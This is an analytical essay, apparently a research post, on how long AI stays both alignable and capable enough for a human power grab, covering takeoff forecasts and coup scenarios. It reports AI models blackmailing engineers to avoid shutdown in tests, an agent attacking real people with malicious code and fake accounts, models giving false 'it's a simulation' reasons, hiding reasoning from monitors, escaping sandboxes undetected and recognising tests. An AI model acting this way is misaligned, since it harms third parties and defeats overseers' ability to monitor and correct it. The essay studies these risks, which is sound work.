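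Filan objected that a company that created a secretly loyal AI should be worried, because it would have shown that its AI can hide a goal, and the AI might be hiding one from the company too. Davidson answered that an AI able to deceive isn't necessarily inclined to, and that the company might have good evidence about the AI's inclinations from studying its internal workings throughout training. The company could also keep some sophisticated tests that it never taught the AI to pass. An AI that fooled outside auditors, whose tests are weaker, might still be unable to fool the company.

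Some experimental evidence supports this. According to *The Problem*, Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" researchers trained a model on secret instructions, and it kept them secret during evaluations. It also tried, incompetently, to calculate when lying to its evaluators would get it released. Deliberate training had thus already produced a hidden goal while the model was still bad at planning its own deception.

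But a model could also learn to scheme gradually during training. In Cotra's story, Alex learns to deceive over a huge number of training tasks because its judges keep rewarding deception they don't notice. Nobody directs this process, but it could involve more trial and error than any plotter would pay for. Davidson's comparison with a few seconds of thought fits a model that suddenly decides to scheme much better than one that training has been teaching to deceive all along.

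The million AIs in Davidson's example also have to be honest. If they had secret goals, they could make the new model loyal to themselves and tell the company's leaders that everything had gone to plan. His ordering is therefore most convincing if alignment has worked up to that point.

Company leaders would have to both create a secret loyalty and keep it hidden. They can examine their own models better than outsiders can, and their window for a power grab depends on that advantage. If outside auditors had equally good tests, they could find any secret loyalty that the company could safely create. If nobody's tests worked any more, the company could hide the loyalty from auditors but couldn't know whom the AI served.

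### What training achieved in 2026

The most encouraging evidence from 2026 is about training that carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. It concludes that the main cause was safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not cover situations where a model uses software tools to act on its own.

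They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of such examples brought it down to about 1%.

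The researchers then trained the model on a task much less like the test, giving good advice to people who faced their own ethical dilemmas. This worked about as well as the best other method with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why.

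In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In these experiments, such improvements lasted through later training that rewarded the model for doing well on tasks, and alignment continued to improve. Cotra's argument gives reason to worry about that stage because it could teach a model to deceive its judges.

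These results show that developers could repair a serious failure in models of this strength, and that the repair could extend beyond the cases they trained on. This is evidence against the view that alignment is already hopeless, and it is consistent with the window still being open. The results are little help in predicting when the window will close, because the researchers could recognise blackmail, and their methods might work less well on misconduct that people can't identify.

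Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models did. The researchers called such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The result supports Davidson's point that a model can learn to pass a known test, though Anthropic wasn't trying to hide anything. Misbehaviour was also more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so good conduct seems to have been partly tied to the Claude character. If a usurper gave a model a new name and role, some of its training might no longer apply.

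### The July incident

A cyber test in July 2026 produced a more worrying result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Incident Report* that on July 28 its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AI agents in a test had been acting against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unauthorised action in 10 runs. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 separate actions by two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

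Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the runs that went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the model's 43 runs, or about 21%, went wrong. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI knows of no real-world harm.

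The conditions made misconduct more likely. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, leaving it with no apparent solution, which pushed the models to try more extreme methods. AISI hadn't told them to avoid manipulating people because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

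In October AISI published a study of why the model had behaved this way, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the test in simulation, examined the model's reasoning and questioned it about what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

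AISI (2026) defines alignment as reliably acting as intended, which includes respecting limits. Mythos 5 clearly failed by that definition, but it seems to have done so by pursuing its assigned task too ruthlessly, with no sign of a long-term plan of its own. Some usurpers might welcome an AI that attacks strangers to finish a job, but less so if it acted without permission while they were trying to keep a plot secret.

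The incident therefore shows that a very capable model was imperfectly aligned, but it doesn't show that the window has closed. The invalid justifications are a more serious sign. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, because someone who reads the model's reasoning finds an innocent explanation for a harmful act. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it thinks the situation is simulated.

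Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated test, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If better training explains it, developers are keeping up with the difficulty of alignment, and the window may be staying open. But if the models attacked less because they recognized the test, they may be no safer than before, and it has become harder for their operators to tell.

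### Monitoring in December

The best evidence that the window may be closing comes from AISI's research on monitoring. Developers often use one AI to watch another, checking its actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved and that oversight therefore matters more. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

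One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best for any model was about 6 minutes. A model's written reasoning reveals less as the model becomes able to work out more without writing it down.

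AISI also told models to leave particular things out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to.

In another experiment, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can access and do. The monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. For an even newer model, which AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT, the figure was 32%.

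The 45% excludes the 64% of all runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Models are also getting better at recognising tests. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. When a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. If it suspects this almost every time, evaluators have few chances to observe how it behaves otherwise.

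Together these results suggest that AI is moving towards the threshold at which failures are hard to detect. They don't show that AI has crossed that threshold, because the models were following instructions when they hid their reasoning, and a model that can hide its reasoning may not have any goals of its own to conceal. Monitoring both actions and reasoning would also catch more than monitoring actions alone. But if a model did acquire goals of its own, its operators would be less likely to notice than they would have been a year earlier.

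The same trend could help a usurper at first. A company's leaders can create a secret loyalty only if outside evaluators are unlikely to find it, and it is harder to find in models that reveal less of their reasoning. Weaker monitoring could therefore give the leaders an opportunity to seize power, but it could also end that opportunity by making the models too hard to align, and the leaders might have no reliable way to tell which was happening.

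## How takeoff speed sets the length of the window

The length of the window is the gap in AI capability between its opening and its closing, divided by the speed of AI progress. We can measure the gap in years of progress at the old pace, where one year is roughly what AI gained in a typical year before it began to speed up its own development. Three years of such progress separate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from ChatGPT, and another three separate the first ChatGPT from o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Nobody has measured the gap for this window, so the gaps in the examples below are only illustrative.

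### Dividing the gap by the speed

Suppose AI would take three years at the old pace to go from human-level to hard-to-align. If it progresses ten times faster the whole way, the window shrinks from three years to 3.6 months.

The speed of AI progress may change while the window is open. The window's length is then the sum of each part of the gap divided by the speed at which AI crosses it. If the gap would take three years to cross at the old pace, but progress becomes ten times faster after the first year, the window lasts 1 + 2/10 years, or 1.2 years.

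Progress is slow for most of that time. If the final burst were a hundred times faster than the old pace instead of ten, the window would still last 1.02 years. If the burst came before the window opened, the window would open sooner but would not be any shorter. So a forecast of very fast progress implies a short window only if the fast progress happens while the window is open.

If alignment becomes hard before AI is strong enough for a power grab, there is no window at any takeoff speed. Slower progress would only lengthen the period in which AI is untrustworthy but still too weak for one.

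Faster AI progress can also eliminate a window that depends on deployment. An army might need a year to buy and install machines once the AI for them exists, however fast AI is improving. If hard-to-align AI arrives three years after the AI for the machines, the window lasts two years. If AI progresses twice as fast, the gap shrinks to 18 months and the window to six months. At three times the original pace, alignment becomes hard just as the machines are ready, so there is no window.

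### What happens once AI does AI research

The main reason to expect much faster progress is that AI could take over AI research. If this made progress keep accelerating without more chips, it would be a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden modelled one in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

Their model starts when a company deploys AI that can do all of its AI research. They assume it replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. They hold the company's supply of chips constant and simulate a feedback loop in which research produces better AI, which then does more research.

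The result depends mainly on three quantities:

- **The initial speed-up.** Davidson and Houlden estimate that software would at first improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This is far below 900 because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and because many researchers working at once get in each other's way. In a survey that they cite, five AI researchers estimated that such AI would make overall AI progress between 2 and 20 times as fast.
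- **The returns to research.** Each improvement makes AI a better researcher, but it also uses up some of the easy ideas. The balance between these effects determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after the initial jump.
- **The distance to the limits of software.** They assume that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reached a ceiling. That corresponds to 6 to 16 years' worth of progress.

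They express the returns to research as a number, *r*, and calculate how long each doubling of software efficiency takes compared with the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

Here *p* is smaller when extra researchers working in parallel add less. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is 2 and *p* is 0.5, for example, each doubling takes about 84% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5 and *p* is still 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last, so progress slows. Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. They lower *r* towards zero as software nears its ceiling, so even an explosion eventually ends.

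The initial jump matters a great deal even without acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and chips each contributed half of recent AI progress. If software progress stays eight times as fast for a year, AI therefore makes four years' worth of overall progress in that year, even with no new chips.

They ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. At least three years' worth of progress fitted into a year or less in about 60% of runs, and into four months in about 40%. At least ten years' worth fitted into a year in about 20% of runs, and into four months in about 10%. They thought fitting thirty years' worth into a year would require a radically new way of building AI.

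If the three-year gap fell within that burst, these results would imply about a 60% chance that the window lasted a year or less. For a ten-year gap, the chance would be about 20%. Most of the uncertainty about the window's length could therefore come from the size of the gap, which the model doesn't estimate.

Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers. The estimated distance to the limits of software is especially uncertain and partly guesswork. The model assumes smooth trends, so it leaves out sudden breakthroughs and the possibility that current methods stop working soon after AI takes over research. It also holds the number of chips constant, which makes the estimated takeoff too slow if companies keep buying more. But it assumes that nobody pauses to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risk, and any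 such pause would lengthen the takeoff.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, divides the same process into stages. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. Its newer *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives slower takeoffs on average than the model behind *AI 2027*.

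The first stage ends with an automated coder, which can replace all the programmers at a company that develops advanced AI. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete too. This requires AI to match the best human's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the last stage, AI improves itself. It first at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then reaches superintelligence, which the group defines as a lead over the best humans that is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

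Faster coding helps less and less over time because the company has only enough chips for a limited number of experiments. A very fast takeoff usually requires AI's research taste to improve quickly enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With the group's median settings, taste improves slightly too slowly, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if nothing else improved. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings get faster. The company's chip supply also keeps growing in this model, so AI can reach superintelligence even after an intelligence explosion dies out. The simulated time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence can be as short as a few months.

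In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would take under three years. The model gave 26% and 43% with his settings. He raised the model's numbers because it omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because companies with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo also adjusted the model's results towards faster takeoff, and he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates.

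In August 2026, the group revised its forecasting model to include a delay, because a company has to train a new AI model before it can benefit from most software improvements (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). This made very fast takeoffs less likely. On its own, the change would lower Lifland's December percentages somewhat, but he also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which would raise them. Halstead allowed a 25% chance that unknown delays would make the step from automated coding to expert-level AI take at least six months. He also shortened some of the slowest simulated takeoffs because he expected AI to eventually speed up chip production.

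METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a deliberately simpler alternative to the AI Futures model. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, uses 8 adjustable quantities instead of 33. Kwa assumes that AI never automates quite all of AI research and that people have to do the rest. If AI does half the work, people can concentrate on the other half and their labour goes twice as far. If it does 99%, their labour goes a hundred times as far.

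Kwa's median forecast was 99% automation in 2032, with research output reaching 300 to 3,000 times its earlier level by 2035. So AI could transform research even without full automation or superhuman taste. But he wrote that his model predicts when automation will arrive, not the takeoff afterwards. Since the model has no separate stage for superhuman research taste, takeoff could be faster than its results suggest. The 2032 date therefore gives little information about whether a window opening around then would last months or years.

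### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

The new evidence has mostly pointed to faster progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, and the gains were mainly in programming and mathematics. Those gains matter for AI research, but they are weaker evidence about how soon AI could govern a country or command an army.

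A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

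A steady doubling time is an ordinary exponential trend, so tenfold growth in the time horizon doesn't mean that AI is crossing the gap ten times faster. The time horizon also describes the length of tasks, which may not correspond to any fixed number of years of general progress. Lifland and colleagues point out that nobody knows what time horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. The measurements show that AI is approaching automated research quickly, but they don't show how much faster progress would become once it got there.

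METR also investigated Anthropic directly, using confidential information from the company, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't fully check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

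If that pace applied throughout the window, a three-year gap would take 18 months to cross, or about 12 to 28 months across METR's range. The gap would shrink this much even with humans still doing part of the research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if faster AI research speeds up AI research further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that METR's findings imply AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4%. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all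 tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

Some observers explain the acceleration without AI-driven research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), noted that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Anthropic may have started to benefit from the same kind of training a year later. If so, the doubling was a single step up and is not a reason to expect another.

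There is a similar disagreement about pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published results for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham used these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster.

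In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw suggested a mundane explanation, which was that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used spare computing power. Loss would then fall sharply, but it couldn't keep falling at that rate for long.

Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, when companies use reinforcement learning to teach models to solve problems and carry out tasks. Kaplan stresses this limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Lorica gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026): GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. AI can therefore improve a lot while loss stays the same, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss shouldn't be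 counted in the formula as a sevenfold acceleration in AI. The acceleration in loss does suggest that at least one important source of progress was not running out in 2026.

### Whether a shortage of chips would slow takeoff

The most common argument against a software intelligence explosion is that research needs experiments, which need chips. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers, each would have a hundredth as much computing power. In the strongest version of this view, progress can't go much faster than whichever grows more slowly, the number of researchers or the amount of computing power, so extra AI researchers would soon make little difference.

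Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion could continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, whereas Forethought expects at least several tenfold improvements. Forethought equates each one with about a year of progress at the old pace. If Erdil and Barnett are right and the gap is three years at the old pace, an explosion might quickly close a third of it, but the speed of progress after that would depend on new chips. The window could then last for years even after AI had taken over AI research.

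The models differ on how well labour can replace chips. In Forethought's model and Kwa's, more labour always helps, though with steeply diminishing returns. For example, with values in the range that Kwa uses, making human labour a hundred times as productive speeds up research only about threefold if the company gets no more chips. In the AI Futures model, labour is slightly less able to replace chips, so more labour alone can speed up progress only up to a ceiling.

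Better researchers can also get more from the chips they have. They can run smaller experiments, find bugs sooner and abandon bad ideas before using much computing power on them. AI researchers surveyed for *AI 2027* expected to progress only about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. That suggests computing power is a modest bottleneck, but the researchers were guessing about conditions they hadn't experienced, and the effect of cutting human researchers' chips may be a poor guide to what happens when AI labour grows 900-fold.

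METR's assessment of Anthropic added new evidence to the debate over takeoff speed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. He concluded that the first link was much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate improvement in AI had led to a large increase in labour.

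On the second link, he argued that extra labour had already roughly doubled the pace, even though computing power had not grown any faster. This rules out the strongest bottleneck view, under which the extra labour should have achieved little. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which he had always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, in which case AI researchers couldn't discover or benefit from them until the company had more chips.

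The third link seemed only a little stronger to Davidson. If AI research sped up mainly because of AI labour, there is less reason to think progress itself had become easier. But if AI labour contributed little, as nostalgebraist's explanation implies, something else must have made progress easier. Davidson therefore thinks that anyone who accepts that progress has accelerated must consider at least one of the links stronger than before.

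Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the evidence on the second link. He thinks computing power for experiments was a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had found that faster growth in training runs was not a large part of the explanation, but a company could use more chips for experiments without speeding up the growth of its final training runs. If Anthropic did this, extra chips explain some of the acceleration that Davidson credits to labour, and the bottleneck may be stronger than Davidson thinks.

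Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, and said it could still go either way. Without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. A three-year gap would then take 12 to 18 months to cross, if all of it came after automation.

The bottleneck debate therefore matters most for whether the window could last only weeks or a few months. If the gap would take three years or less to cross at the usual pace of progress, the window could last about a year without an explosion. If it would take ten years, a two- or threefold speed-up would still leave a window of more than three years, and only an explosion could make it short.

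### Why the forecasts don't measure the window directly

None of these forecasts has milestones that match the opening and closing of the window. Forethought's model begins when AI can do all of a company's AI research, and Lifland's December forecast begins at automated coding. A head of state might be able to seize power with obedient machines before either milestone, or might have to wait until long afterwards to have enough of them.

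AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks is probably the milestone closest to the window's opening, and it is near the level where Forethought's analysis of coups starts. For a group that needed such AI, the forecast of 35% to 65% before 2028 mainly concerns when the window might open. Fast progress from automated research to that level would open the window sooner, but the window's length would depend on what happened next.

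Even that step may be slower than the AI Futures Project expects. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings can't show whether an AI that excels at research will soon excel at everything else. People who expect slower progress often argue that AI companies will have trouble collecting data in other fields. Strategy and politics may be among those fields, since Davidson expects AI to learn strategy later than coding. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore exist for some time before company leaders could use AI to plan a coup.

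The forecasts are even less informative about when the window closes. The AI Futures model tracks what AI can do, but has no milestone for when operators can no longer rely on their AI. Superintelligence might be a reasonable stand-in for someone who expects alignment to stay manageable until then, but others expect trouble much earlier.

The window can be shorter or longer than the takeoff, depending on when AI becomes capable enough for a power grab and when it becomes hard to align. Suppose AI automates coding in January 2028, outperforms top experts in January 2030 and becomes superintelligent in July 2030. The forecasters would record a takeoff of two and a half years. If alignment became hard only at superintelligence, a company that needed AI that outperforms top experts to seize power would have a six-month window. If alignment became hard when AI outperformed top experts, the company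 would have no window, but a president who had enough obedient machines by January 2027 would have had a three-year window.

Takeoff speed may also change the gap in capability between human-level AI and hard-to-align AI. If alignment research falls behind as capabilities advance faster, alignment could become hard at a lower level of capability. Suppose that doubling the speed also reduced the gap from three years of progress at the original speed to two. The window would then shrink from three years to one, instead of to 18 months. If AI sped up alignment research as much as everything else, the gap might stay the same or even grow, as in Davidson's hope that each generation of AI will help align the next.

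The people with the shortest timelines mostly doubt that this will happen. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, which they expect before AI that outperforms top experts at everything. If they are right, alignment will become hard before AI beats top experts, so a group that needs AI that good would have no window. Only a group that could seize power with weaker AI would have one, and it might already be open or open very soon.

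Christiano, who in 2018 considered a slow takeoff more likely, has also become more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano said in November that AI was on course for very rapid progress and that an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months. If it did, any remaining window would last no longer than that, however long it took to get from automated coding to superintelligence.

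## Power grabs when takeoff is slow

If takeoff is slow and alignment stays manageable, the window could last for years. A leader could then seize power through a long series of decisions that each look ordinary. But each election, budget and court case during those years would give other people a chance to stop the leader.

### What a leader could do with several years

A head of state with five years could automate much of an army by using machines to replace soldiers and officials who retired. He could start with jobs where few people would object, such as guarding depots or processing permits. He could also wait for critics' terms to end and appoint friendlier people. Each step would leave fewer people able to refuse to carry out the next.

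Opponents of a gradual coup have to agree on which step went too far, and anyone who protests early may seem to be overreacting, whereas a sudden coup alarms them all on the same day. The soldiers Singh describes face a similar problem, since each hesitates to resist until he expects others to join him.

A slow takeoff would also give the leader time to learn whether the machines obey. Armies could use them for years in exercises, at borders and in crowd control, and he could watch how they respond to orders of doubtful legality. Some doubt would remain, because he couldn't rehearse the coup itself without revealing it. But when AI improves slowly, a system with a two-year record is still close to the best available, whereas when it improves quickly, he has to choose between a system he has tested and a much stronger one he hasn't.

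The Pentagon already prefers new systems. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a memo that requires it to give its forces the latest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for anyone, including a usurper, to learn how a model behaves.

Without AI, executive coups have usually taken years. A leader could therefore finish one within the window only if the window were long, AI sped up the process, or he had weakened the courts and legislature before the window opened.

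### Why officeholders gain more than companies

Delay helps a president more than it helps the leaders of an AI company. A president can command the armed forces whether or not his AI is better than everyone else's, and he can buy more machines every year. A company's main advantage is its lead over competitors, who can catch up. Its leaders would also have to keep a plot secret for longer. They would do best to act soon after gaining a decisive lead, but in a slow takeoff they might never gain one.

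Companies could still gain power gradually by becoming part of the government. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives a hypothetical example. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and its rivals follow within months. The US government, worried about China, merges the country's AI projects under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers.

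By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could openly take over the council, but they don't need to, because the AI systems that draft and evaluate its proposals already favour them.

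AI advances quickly in this story, but the politics take six years. For much of that time, the executives depend on a hidden bias in their AI that less advanced models cannot detect. A slow takeoff would make the bias difficult to hide, since competitors would probably have models good enough to look for it. The executives would have an easier time if the government had already merged the competitors into one project.

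80,000 Hours also describes how citizens could lose power without anyone plotting it. Governments have a financial reason to serve their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If governments got most of their revenue from AI companies, they would lose that reason and might cater to the companies instead. This would weaken the people who could resist a power grab, though it wouldn't be one in itself. Citizens would have the most bargaining power early in the window, while the economy still needed their work.

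### Why power might stay distributed

80,000 Hours considers AI-driven concentration of power one of the world's most pressing problems, but thinks it is far from guaranteed. One reason is that automating AI research might speed up progress only a little, in which case competitors would have time to catch up and no developer could build and keep a large lead. Companies competing for customers would also keep selling them better models. If progress came to depend less on expensive initial training and more on how long a model works on each problem, more companies might be able to reach the frontier.

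Wider access to AI would help the people who have to notice a power grab. Journalists could use it to search procurement records, and opposition parties could use it to examine a proposed law. Wider access would help less once a leader has automated his forces, so it needs to happen before then.

Existing institutions might also respond well enough to prevent a power grab. Voters, the media and current politicians stand to lose if a small group takes control, and 80,000 Hours expects them to fight hard if they can tell what is happening, but says they might not be able to. AI developers may work in secret, people may rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, and those with the best AI could use it to lobby individual legislators. Officials could also remove safeguards that became inconvenient.

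A slow takeoff weakens part of this reply. 80,000 Hours argues that the public may be confused partly because events move too fast to follow, and it warns that elections could come too rarely to have much influence. But any five-year period in the United States includes at least one presidential election and two congressional ones. A governing party that might soon lose office also has a reason to support neutral rules for military AI, because its opponents could inherit the systems. However, a leader who expects to lose may use them before he has to hand them over.

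Fear of misalignment could also protect institutions. 80,000 Hours expects this fear to make people slower to deploy AI and plotters less willing to trust it. If the window is long, this protection would probably fade, because years of AI following instructions would reassure a usurper as much as anyone else.

80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for the companies to seize power but easier for officials to do so. That is a serious drawback in a slow takeoff, where officials have a better opportunity to seize power than companies do. Sharing oversight among the legislature, courts and outside auditors, and giving them all access to strong AI, would reduce this risk somewhat.

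These mechanisms could make a power grab less likely each year than the year before, even as the cumulative risk grows. How much they help depends partly on whether slow progress keeps rivals close in capability.

### How one project could keep its lead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that slow progress need not keep rivals close together. He assumed that takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with progress spread across many projects. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take over the world. He was mainly worried about an unaligned AI in the leading project and did not expect a human group to take over the world, but his argument about leads applies to both.

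He began with military history, where iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be.

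Leads of that size are common. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. An AI project could use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret, so it could pull ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Investors or a government could support it while it had little to sell. Kokotajlo also expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would be much the same.

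Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had assumed that a project three years ahead could stay three years ahead as progress accelerated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 more than its nearest rival. The rival needs three years to reach the leader's current position. If both start gaining 1,000 ideas a year, it needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 more ideas than its rival, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace.

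Whether the leader could do this depends on where its ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of their acceleration comes from a wind blowing on both, the distance grows slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. The wind stands for discoveries that anyone can use. He concludes that the more widely progress is shared, the harder it is for one project to gain a decisive advantage.

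Even with this correction, power could become unequal. Kokotajlo still believed that leads of four months to three years are common, and that such a lead would be enough if it lasted. He thought a company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. In the discussion of his review, he also accepted that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as AI research, which would help the leader keep its secrets, but he was unsure whether this would outweigh the effect he had missed.

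Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major country could pull ahead of the others, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the US government if it could take it over from within, through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually imagined that AI systems had already taken over the company, but human executives could try the same thing.

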